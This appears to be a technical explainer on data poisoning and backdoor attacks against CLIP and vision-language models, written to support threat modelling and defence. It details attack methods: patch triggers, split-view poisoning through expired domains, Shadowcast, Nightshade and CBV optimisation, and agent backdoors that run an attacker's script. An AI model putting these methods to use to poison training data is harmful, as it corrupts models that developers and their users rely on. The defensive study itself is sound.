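# Data poisoning and domain-shifted triggers in multimodal model training, and how to defend against them

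## How models learn from images and text, and what a poisoned example changes

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants or alters a small number of examples in a machine-learning model's training data, and the developer unknowingly trains the model on them. Models that learn from images paired with text are vulnerable because their developers collect the pairs from the open web, in quantities too large for anyone to check. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on 400 million such pairs. Many later systems process images with CLIP or a similar model.

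A successful attack often leaves a backdoor in the model. This is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a certain pattern, called the trigger, is present, and behave normally otherwise. In an example from *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), a small square patch pasted onto any photograph makes the poisoned model classify the photograph as "banana". Without the patch, the model recognises churches and dogs about as well as it did before.

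In *BadNets*, an early patch attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stamped one or a few bright pixels into the corner of pictures of handwritten digits, gave the stamped copies wrong labels, and trained an ordinary classifier on these and the clean pictures. The classifier then gave more than 99% of stamped digits the wrong labels they had chosen. For street signs, they used a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the classifier labelled a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Researchers still call a fixed visible patch a BadNets trigger, though newer attacks often optimise the pattern by computer.

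### How CLIP learns

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP scales every list to length one, so that only its direction matters. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

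Training goes batch by batch. With N pictures and their N captions there are N × N ways to put one picture with one caption, and only N of them are right. (Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.) Training reduces a quantity, the contrastive loss, that is low when the right pairings have high similarity and the wrong ones have low similarity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

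$s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of a true pair. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that is also adjusted during training, and a smaller $\tau$ makes small differences in similarity count more. The fraction in the first sum is the probability the model assigns to caption $i$ being the right one for image $i$, among all the captions in the batch. The second sum does the same for matching each caption to an image. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, so the loss is close to zero when the model assigns a probability near 1 to every correct match in the batch.

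A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category ("a photo of a banana", "a photo of a church"), and the model compares the picture with each caption and assigns it to the category whose caption is most similar.

### What a poisoned pair does to the loss

Suppose a batch partway through training holds three pairs. Two are clean. The third is a photograph of a church with the patch in one corner, and the attacker has replaced its caption with "a photo of a banana". The similarities below are illustrative, and $\tau$ is 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

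| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car photo | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Church photo with patch | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the bottom row, the similarities divided by $\tau$ are 1, 2 and 1, and their exponentials are 2.7, 7.4 and 2.7. The banana caption has a probability of 2.7/12.8, or 21%, which adds 1.55 to the sum. The terms for the dog and the car, with probabilities of 99%, add about 0.01 each. The batch loss, averaged over all six terms, is 0.45, and the poisoned pair accounts for 98% of it.

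Training lowers the loss by small steps. For the patched image, the first sum gives a step in the direction

$$v_3-(p_1v_1+p_2v_2+p_3v_3)$$

where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the embeddings of the three captions and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are their probabilities, here 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. That amounts to a pull of 0.79 towards the banana caption, a push of 0.58 away from the car and a push of 0.21 away from the dog. Once the similarity to "banana" has climbed to 0.6 and the similarity to the car caption has dropped to 0.1, the loss of the batch is down to 0.013 and the pull has almost gone.

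The network could lower the loss on this one example just as well by memorising the church as by linking the patch to "banana". An attacker who wants a trigger therefore puts the same patch on many unrelated pictures and gives them all banana captions. Correctly captioned photographs of churches weaken any link the network forms between church shapes and "banana". The link between the patch and "banana" remains because the patch appears only with that word.

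Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that training could instead move the caption's embedding towards the picture and leave the image encoder unchanged. Their attack uses many different captions about the target because they reason that changing the embedding of one patch is simpler than changing the embedding of every caption. With a few hundred poisoned pairs among three million, the attack worked about half the time.

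Inside a poisoned model, whether an image contains the trigger matters much more than what the image shows. Carlini and Terzis found that pairs of patched images had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. Bansal and colleagues used a faint pattern blended over the whole image instead of a patch, and compared images with their triggered copies. The average similarity between an image and its copy was 0.8 in a clean CLIP and 0.19 in the poisoned one.

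### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned example | A training example that an attacker planted or altered to change what the model learns | The patched church captioned "a photo of a banana" |
| Poisoning rate | The share of the training set that is poisoned | 1,500 such pairs among 500,000: 0.3% |
| Trigger | The pattern in an image or text that activates a backdoor | The patch |
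| Backdoor | A learned rule that gives the attacker's output when the trigger is present, with normal behaviour otherwise | Any patched photo reads as "banana" |
| Targeted poisoning | Poisoning that changes the output for one chosen input or concept, with no trigger | One particular church photo reads as "banana" with nothing pasted on it |
| Dirty-label poisoning | The attacker changes the text so that it no longer fits the image | A patched church with a banana caption |
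| Clean-label poisoning | The text still fits what a person sees | A patched banana captioned "a ripe banana" |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's output | 946 of 1,000 patched photos of other things read as "banana": 94.6% |
| Domain shift | A difference in style, subject or wording between the data at one stage and the data at another | Training on holiday photos, then use on scanned forms |
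| Domain-shifted trigger | A trigger planted in one kind of data and then used on another | The patch, learned from holiday photos, makes a scanned form read as "banana" |

A clean-label attack relies on the same training loss as a dirty-label one. The patch still appears with banana captions more often than it would by chance, but each caption matches its image, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong.

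Domain shift can weaken a trigger but leave it partly effective. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor triggered by a sticker on American street signs and retrained only its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The sticker had cut accuracy on the American signs to 1.3%. On the Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% without the sticker and 61.6% with it, while a network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the sticker was added. More recent attacks do better, including one that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) describe in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. It plants its backdoor using only data unlike the victim's own, and the backdoor still works on the inputs the model receives in use.

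### From CLIP to a model that answers questions

CLIP can only compare images with text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Developers build one by joining an image encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture as a run of extra "words" next to the question. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA, an early and widely copied VLM, from CLIP's image encoder and a language model named Vicuna, with a single matrix as the projector.

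They first trained the matrix alone, on 595,000 captioned images. They then used instruction tuning, which is further training on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and the desired answer. The loss in this stage is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word of the answer, based on the image, the instruction and the words before it. LLaVA had 158,000 such examples, including conversations, long descriptions and questions that require reasoning. A text-only GPT model wrote them from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images, so false information in a caption could end up in the answers.

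In LLaVA, instruction tuning changed the projector and the language model. The image encoder stayed frozen, meaning that its weights never moved. Practice has since divided:

- *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still follows the LLaVA recipe, with the encoder frozen throughout.
- *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the updating of every part as the general recipe for instruction tuning.
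- Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts with the projector alone, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and then trains all parts together on more than two trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image) before any fine-tuning on instructions.
- *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) lists a model built on Llama 3.1 that does the reverse of LLaVA: the encoder and the connecting layers learn, and the language model stays fixed.

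*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that experiments on whether freezing the encoder helps have given mixed results. The question barely applies to some newer models, because their developers train them on images and text together from the start and, as *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) finds, the separate projector is shrinking or disappearing.

A VLM that uses a frozen encoder is still exposed to poisoning in the data someone else used to train that encoder. If the encoder has a backdoor, every VLM built on it receives the same distorted features from an image containing the trigger, and the language model has no other access to the image. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, put a backdoor into a CLIP encoder and built LLaVA on top. When they added the trigger to a photograph of a bus, LLaVA described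 it as a painting of a woman, "possibly a portrait of Mona Lisa". The attack succeeded on close to 100% of triggered images and lowered the average score on eight benchmarks of clean images by 1.4 points. It worked equally well when the same encoder was used in a larger LLaVA, with no further work by the attacker.

They did this by fine-tuning the encoder directly with a loss they designed, not by poisoning data. When they tried two caption-poisoning attacks, the triggered images moved towards the chosen picture by only about 0.03 in cosine similarity. They argue that captions carry too little detail to make one image imitate another. The banana patch needs only the concept, not a particular photograph, so their test does not rule it out. But a VLM usually takes its features from a layer before CLIP's final embedding, and the contrastive loss shapes that layer less directly, so a high ASR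 in CLIP does not measure the ASR in a VLM built on it.

Unfreezing the encoder may weaken an inherited backdoor or leave it almost untouched. Bansal and colleagues got both results, using different training objectives. Even if the encoder is clean, poisoned instruction data can plant a backdoor in the projector and the language model.

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

An accuracy test runs the model on held-out examples and counts the right answers. If none of the pictures carries the patch, the score doesn't measure the patch's effect. Gu and colleagues' single-target backdoored digit classifiers had an error rate on clean digits at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a classifier trained on clean data, and sometimes lower.

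The same holds for CLIP. Bansal and colleagues trained the publicly released model further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, while the patch reached an ASR of 94.6%. Many harmless changes to the training data could cause a 1.2-point drop, and a team that trains a model from scratch has no clean version to compare it with. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) later reached an ASR of 99.99% at the same poisoning rate of 0.3%, and the loss of clean accuracy stayed below 0.8% even with defences in place. The full method assumes an attacker who controls the training run as well as the data, so the result shows the upper end of the threat rather than what a few planted web pages would achieve.

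A test set held out from the training collection is no better. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 pairs contains about one poisoned pair, captioned "banana". If the model matches the patched church with that caption, that counts as a correct answer.

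## Deciding which attacks to plan for

Accuracy tests rarely expose a backdoor, so a developer has to work out in advance who could have planted one and through which part of the data. For example, someone who buys an abandoned website can change pictures in a training set but not their captions, while someone who uploads a pretrained image encoder controls all of its weights. The developer also needs to know how many poisoned examples an attack requires, because that determines which of these people are worth planning for.

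### How much poison CLIP needs

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned web images. For targeted poisoning, they chose a random picture and a random ImageNet category, then added copies of the picture with captions that mentioned the category. They trained 32 models and counted how often the model put the picture in the chosen category. Three poisoned image-caption pairs were enough for a 40% success rate. Their backdoor, which used a patch covering less than 1% of the image, needed about 300 pairs to reach 50%.

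| Attack | Share of pairs | In 3 million pairs | In 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning (40% success) | 0.0001% | 3 | 400 |
| Backdoor (50% success) | 0.01% | 300 | 40,000 |

Earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary image classifiers needed about 1% of the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to place four million images in a dataset the size of CLIP's. The last column of the table is a projection that assumes the attack needs the same share of a larger dataset. That assumption is probably wrong, and it probably overstates how many images an attacker would need.

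### Web-crawled pairs

The simplest route is to publish a web page. Its owner chooses both the picture and the caption, but can't control whether a crawler visits or whether the developer's cleaning steps keep the pair. Attackers can also post on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections and other public discussion pages as a way into the training text of language models. It introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted content survives crawling and curation, and concludes that this route is possible.

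Many image-text datasets have a further weakness because their publishers distribute links instead of images. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million image links, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves, so every developer has to download them, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different images from the same links. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the developer see different images at the same link.

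The buyer of a domain cannot edit the captions or add links to the list, but they can look for expired domains whose captions already contain the word they need. If the list pairs "a ripe banana on a table" with a dead link, the domain's new owner can serve a patched image of a church, which makes a dirty-label pair, or a patched image of a banana, which makes a clean-label one.

An attacker can cheaply poison a dataset by buying expired domains that it links to. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and $1,000 would buy at least 0.05%. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links and some of the domains had expired by then. To find out whether anyone still downloaded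 the older datasets, the team bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned.

They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of the targeted pictures 60% of the time, without altering any captions. The test covered one model and ten target categories. It included only targeted poisoning, so it doesn't show how well a patch backdoor would work under the same restriction.

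Checksums fix the problem of swapped images. A checksum, or cryptographic hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The publisher records one for each image at collection time, and the developer discards every download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added image hashes after the team warned their maintainers, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them, though the developer has to switch it on. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but almost none of the download scripts checked them.

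Hash checks have two limits. They don't help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher collected it, because the hash then matches the poisoned version. They also reject harmless changes, and websites often resize and re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. For a team that can afford the storage, keeping one verified copy of the images is better than downloading them again for each training run.

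Periodic snapshots of Wikipedia are open to a quicker version of the attack. Editors usually undo vandalism, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when it is taken. English Wikipedia's snapshots went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could poison the snapshot copies of 6.5% of articles, ignoring bans and limits on editing speed. Holding each snapshot back for a day and applying moderators' corrections would catch most of these edits.

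### Instruction sets, contributors and downloaded models

Whoever publishes an instruction set controls each image, instruction and answer, and can put a trigger in the image or the instruction. They don't control the other data that the developer mixes in or any later training, both of which can matter a good deal. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on text-only models in which poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, which was an ordinary English sentence. Later preference training on clean pairs of better and worse answers switched the backdoor off. Those pairs covered harmful requests, which the attacker had also targeted, so a developer shouldn't expect unrelated clean data to work as well.

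An attacker can alter less of the dataset through purchased or contributed data. A contractor who writes captions or answers controls the text of a batch, and perhaps its images, but not the rest of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, and that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack much less than that of web poisoning. A supplier may also have scraped the material it sells, in which case the buyer takes on the risks of web data without knowing which pages it came from.

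When a developer downloads an encoder or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), an attacker may have controlled its entire training process, but not what the developer does with it afterwards. Liu and Zhang's poisoned CLIP encoder, which made LLaVA identify the Mona Lisa in a photograph of a bus, is an example. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence, from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no malicious code for a scanner to find.

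An attacker can also create such a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, though advanced AI agents could identify the unusual edits. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft report, discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways of getting coding agents to run an attacker's code. A developer who finds no poison in the training data has therefore checked only the training they did themselves.

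### Attacks on the text side

Most research on CLIP has focused on its image encoder. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2023) used image search to test whether the text encoder is equally vulnerable to attack. They fine-tuned the public CLIP model on captioned photographs, including 125 pairs (0.08%) that matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. Afterwards, searches using new captions about sheep returned an aeroplane in the first five results 86% of the time, compared with 9% for randomly chosen captions. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

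To see which encoder was responsible, they repeated the attack with one or both frozen:

| Encoders that could change | Average rank of the first aeroplane |
|---|---|
| Both | 2.2 |
| Image encoder only | 3.0 |
| Text encoder only | 3.5 |
| Neither | 47.9 |

Either encoder alone could learn the false association. The image embeddings moved further during poisoning, and on both datasets training only the image encoder gave the attack a better average rank. But training only the text encoder more often put a wrong picture in first place. These differences are small compared with the gap between 3.5 and 47.9, so freezing the image encoder during fine-tuning gives little protection against this attack.

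The attack did worst when the target was "person", which Yang and colleagues attribute to the many photographs of chairs, televisions and other things that also have people in them. The association carried over to other data. When they poisoned a different collection, Visual Genome, and searched the original one, the top-five success rate was 88%. Both collections consist of everyday photographs, so this is a mild domain shift.

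### Whether the number or the share matters

A bigger dataset is safer against attacks that need to poison a fixed share of the data, but not against attacks that need only a fixed number of poisoned examples. It may make the second kind easier, because it includes more untrusted sources.

The best evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, however large the dataset, comes from text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionately more text, up to 260 billion tokens, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in it. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though these documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. It did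 not work with 100. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than the amount of clean data when the team fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

But the figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent that operates a computer's command line do something harder, which was to download and run an attacker's script whenever it met a file path containing the word "anthropic". They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training corpus with ordinary-looking technical documents that stated this rule. They then turned the model into an agent through three stages of clean training.

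The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of only 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. By the same measure, the success rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in the agent's input.

The corpus also contained far more poisoned documents than in the 2025 study, about 500,000 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, still ten times the number that Souly and colleagues had needed, success with the rare string fell from 20% to 1.4% in single training runs. This shows that some behaviours take many more examples than others, especially when they have to survive further training. It does not show that the share of poisoned documents matters rather than the number, because the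 corpus stayed the same size and both fell together. Only a test with the same documents in corpora of different sizes could separate them.

There is less evidence for paired data. Carlini and Terzis put 300 patched images into datasets of between 50,000 and three million pairs, and measured how similarly the model represented patched images. The effect stayed the same as the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 patched images, it held in datasets of up to a million pairs and weakened in larger ones. The attack therefore seems to need a minimum number of patched images, which rises slowly with dataset size. Their targeted attack fits this pattern less well. In a different collection of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time, half the rate of three poisoned pairs among three million. Yang and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 0.24% and found no link between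 dataset size and success, but their smallest dataset would still have held several hundred poisoned pairs, which may have been more than enough.

The two text studies give reason to distrust any argument that a small share of poisoned data is harmless. They don't show how much poisoned data an attack on CLIP would need, because CLIP's loss compares each pair with the others in its batch, and neither study tested a trigger in an image. They are more relevant to the language model inside a VLM, which could bring a text-triggered backdoor from its own pretraining. We don't know whether that backdoor would survive instruction tuning with images.

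Using a larger model doesn't protect against these attacks either. In Hu and colleagues' main test, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% on the smallest model to 92.7% on the largest. In Carlini and Terzis' experiments, a model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, and one with 30 million always did.

A sensible plan for web pairs is to assume that an attacker can place 300 to 1,000 poisoned ones, whatever the size of the dataset. A good filter is then one that leaves fewer poisoned pairs than an attack needs, even if the attacker placed many more. A filter that removes 99% of 40,000 poisoned pairs still leaves 400, which is more than the number that worked in an attack on a dataset of three million pairs.

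### Who poisons data in practice

Researchers demonstrated nearly all the attacks described so far on their own models. Most of the people known to be attempting poisoning outside research are protesters. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that alters a picture almost invisibly so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong concept. These people want to spoil models or discourage scraping, and have little use for secret triggers. But the artists' altered pictures reach crawlers with accurate captions, so they are a realistic test of a clean-label defence.

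Evidence of covert attacks is much thinner. Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already used expired domains for an attack, looking for sites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. This is only mildly reassuring, because 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed in some way and the team could inspect only a few thousand domains. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware and take over email accounts, so the skills are common enough. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen neuron editing in use.

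There still seems to be no confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a deployed image-text model through its training data. Successful backdoors are hard to notice, though, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how often anyone has tried. An attack's cost and the access it requires are better guides for planning than past incidents. By both measures, published link lists and downloaded encoders deserve attention first.

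### A threat model to fill in

The amounts in this table are starting points taken from the experiments above, and an attack using a smaller amount could still succeed. The last column is for the details of a particular training run.

| Source | Attacker controls | Attacker does not control | Plan for | Record for this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New web pages | Image and caption | Crawling and curation | 300 pairs | Crawl dates: … Share from unfamiliar sites: … |
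| Published link lists | Image | Caption, choice of links | 1,000 images | Date of list: … Date of download: … Share matching hashes: … |
| Public instruction sets | Image, instruction and answer | Other data, later training | 2% of the examples for one behaviour | Publisher and version: … Later clean training: … |
| Purchased or contributed data | One supplier's batch | The rest of the dataset | The whole batch | Largest supplier's share: … Where its data came from: … |
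| Downloaded encoders and checkpoints | Every weight | Later training | A backdoor with no poisoned data to find | Publisher and file hash: … Parts to be retrained: … |

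## Reviewing examples whose captions look correct

People who check training data by hand usually check whether each caption fits its picture. This catches a picture of a church with a trigger patch captioned "a photo of a banana", but not clean-label poison, where every caption fits. Clean-label poison works either by putting a trigger on many correctly captioned pictures of the same thing, or by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image encoder extracts the wrong features from it.

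Software that checks whether captions match their pictures can also miss poisoned examples. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes pairs with a low CLIP similarity between picture and caption. It removed none of the poisoned examples from one well-known clean-label attack.

### A trigger on correctly captioned pictures

If an attacker pastes a patch only onto correctly captioned pictures of bananas, the model can learn to treat the patch as another sign of a banana.

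This method teaches the trigger only weakly, because the model can already match the picture to its caption using the fruit. In the worked example of CLIP's loss, training pulled the patched church towards the banana caption with a strength of 0.79. If the picture shows a real banana instead, and the model already gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the caption, the pull is 0.013, about a sixtieth as strong. An attacker can make up for this with more examples, a trigger that affects the encoder strongly, or pictures in which the banana is hard to recognise.

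BadCLIP, a forerunner of BadCLIP++, links an optimised visual trigger to the target's text and keeps the captions natural. When Li and colleagues reproduced the attack, it reached an attack success rate of 69.8%. But a natural caption isn't necessarily the picture's original one, so this is only loose evidence for attacks that keep the original captions.

### Changing a picture's features but not its appearance

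*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) describes a targeted poisoning attack meant to make a VLM confuse one concept with another. In one test, the model was meant to answer "Joe Biden" when a user showed it a photograph of Donald Trump. The attack has no trigger, so it affects anyone who asks an ordinary question about such a photograph.

They started with photographs of Biden, had a VLM describe each one, and used a language model to reword the descriptions so that they all named him. They then altered each photograph until an image encoder gave it nearly the same features as a photograph of Trump. The altered picture $x_p$ is the solution to

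$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

$F$ is the image encoder, $x_d$ is the original photograph of Biden, and $x_o$ is a photograph of Trump. The left side is the distance between two sets of features. The condition on the right limits how much any colour value can change. In these experiments, the limit was 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

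Changes this small can have a large effect because a colour picture of 336 × 336 pixels contains 338,688 values, and a computer can choose the direction of each change so that the effects on the encoder's output add up. A person still sees a photograph of Biden, perhaps with a little noise.

The language model inside the VLM receives features typical of Trump together with text about Biden, and learns to connect them. The encoder was frozen in LLaVA-1.5, the main target of the attack, so the misleading features stayed the same throughout training. A real photograph of Trump has similar features, so the trained model responds to it with text about Biden.

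Xu and colleagues mixed their poisoned examples into 3,500 clean image descriptions. With 50 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of about 1.4%, the model identified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of new photographs. In a second test, it mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Thirty examples were enough for an attack success rate above 60%. Scores on two standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

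The team also taught models longer falsehoods, such as that a hamburger and fries are healthy. Their success in getting a model to describe video games as good for children's physical health is less impressive than it looks, because a model trained only on clean data already did so for about half of the test pictures.

The attack was weaker but generally still worked when the alterations were computed with a different VLM from the one attacked. It also survived JPEG compression of the training pictures in three of four tests, so re-saving every picture is not a dependable defence.

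Li and colleagues reproduced Shadowcast in 2026 with an attack success rate of 97%. But they used the same small dataset, so we still don't know how many poisoned examples the attack would need in an instruction-tuning dataset of hundreds of thousands.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied the method to image generators to deter companies from training on artists' work without permission. They altered photographs of dogs so that an encoder extracted cat features from them, but left the dog captions unchanged. A generator trained on enough of these pairs draws a cat when a user asks for a dog.

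They trained three pretrained generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 further pairs, and trained a fourth from scratch on a million. Fifty poisoned examples changed the output for the chosen word 70–80% of the time, and 200 did so more than 84% of the time. On the pretrained models, it took about 750 ordinary mismatched pairs to reach 85%.

Nightshade's correctly captioned pictures worked better than mismatched ones, even though a patched banana affects training only weakly. A Nightshade pair looks correct to a person, but the model processes it as the features of a cat with a caption about a dog, so it can affect training as much as an openly mismatched pair. Shan and colleagues also gave the altered pictures the features of typical, computer-generated cats, so that the examples reinforced one another in training.

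A large training set gives less protection than one might expect, because only a small part of it concerns any one subject. In a public collection of 600 million pairs, about 0.1% of the captions mentioned dogs. For the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned examples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean examples of the same and related concepts, averaging 2% of that number. Text backdoors instead needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. The two attacks probably differ because Nightshade has to override what the model learns about dogs from clean examples, while a backdoor adds a response to a trigger that rarely appears in clean data.

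Replacing every caption with one from a captioning model lowered the attack success rate by less than 6%, because the new captions often mentioned dogs too. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled pictures of puppies and huskies, so a user could not avoid the attack by choosing a related word.

These figures describe generators from 2023 or earlier. Li and colleagues did not include Nightshade in the 19 attacks they tested, so their success with Shadowcast doesn't confirm the figures. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

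### What counts as clean-label

Xu and colleagues call Shadowcast a clean-label attack because each caption agrees with its picture. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, list it as dirty-label because the attacker has to write new text. In their usage, a clean-label attacker takes an existing set of pairs and changes only the pictures. The two definitions come apart in some cases:

| Example | The caption fits the picture | The caption is the original one |
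|---|---|---|
| A patched church with a new banana caption | No | No |
| Shadowcast | Yes | No |
| Nightshade | Yes | Yes |
| CBV | Yes | Yes |
| A church served from an expired link captioned "a ripe banana" | No | Yes |

Someone reviewing data sees only the finished image-caption pair, so the useful test is whether the caption fits the image. By that test, Shadowcast is clean-label and the church image from the expired link is dirty-label, even though nobody changed the link's caption.

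Whether an attack needs new captions still matters when a team decides which attackers to plan for. The buyer of an expired domain, for example, could use Nightshade or CBV but not Shadowcast in its published form, because Shadowcast needs new captions and the buyer can change only the images.

### Clean-label backdoors in captioning models

Shadowcast and Nightshade have no trigger, unlike clean-label backdoors, which existed for image classifiers years before anyone made them work on a model that writes captions. Attackers usually altered correctly labelled pictures so that their features resembled those of a picture with the trigger. The classifier then learned to connect the trigger's features with the label.

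Guo and colleagues argue that this fails on VLMs because a classifier needs only enough information to choose a class. A caption such as "a dog asleep on a red sofa" also depends on colours, positions and the relations between objects, and pictures altered to attack a classifier often carry too little of this detail. The training loss probably adds to the difficulty, because a classifier's loss depends entirely on the one label the attacker cares about, while a captioning model's loss covers every word, and the attacker may care only about "dog". If the picture really shows a dog, the model can also predict that word without using the trigger.

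CBV, the attack that Guo and colleagues propose, redraws part of each picture with a diffusion model. Such a model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The attacker wants a VLM to write "dog" when a picture of a person contains the trigger, and prepares the poisoned examples in four steps:

1. The attacker computes a trigger, a faint pattern that affects almost any picture (a universal perturbation), and adds it to a picture that will serve as a guide.
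2. A method called Grad-CAM marks the parts of the clean picture that matter most to an image model's classification. Only these parts will change.
3. The attacker adds noise to the clean picture and lets the diffusion model remove it, steering each step towards the features of the guide.
4. The redrawn parts go back into the original picture, which keeps its caption.

For the model to learn the word "dog" from these examples, their captions need to mention dogs already. The steering in the third step follows the formula

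$$s'=s+\lambda_I\nabla S_I+\lambda_T\nabla S_T$$

where $s$ is the direction in which the diffusion model would normally move the picture to make it more realistic. $S_I$ is the similarity, according to CLIP, between the unfinished picture and the guide, and $S_T$ is its similarity to a text describing the guide. Each $\nabla$ term is the direction that increases that similarity fastest, and the two weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_T$ set how strongly it counts. Because the guidance comes from CLIP, the attacker needs no access to the VLM that will train on the pictures.

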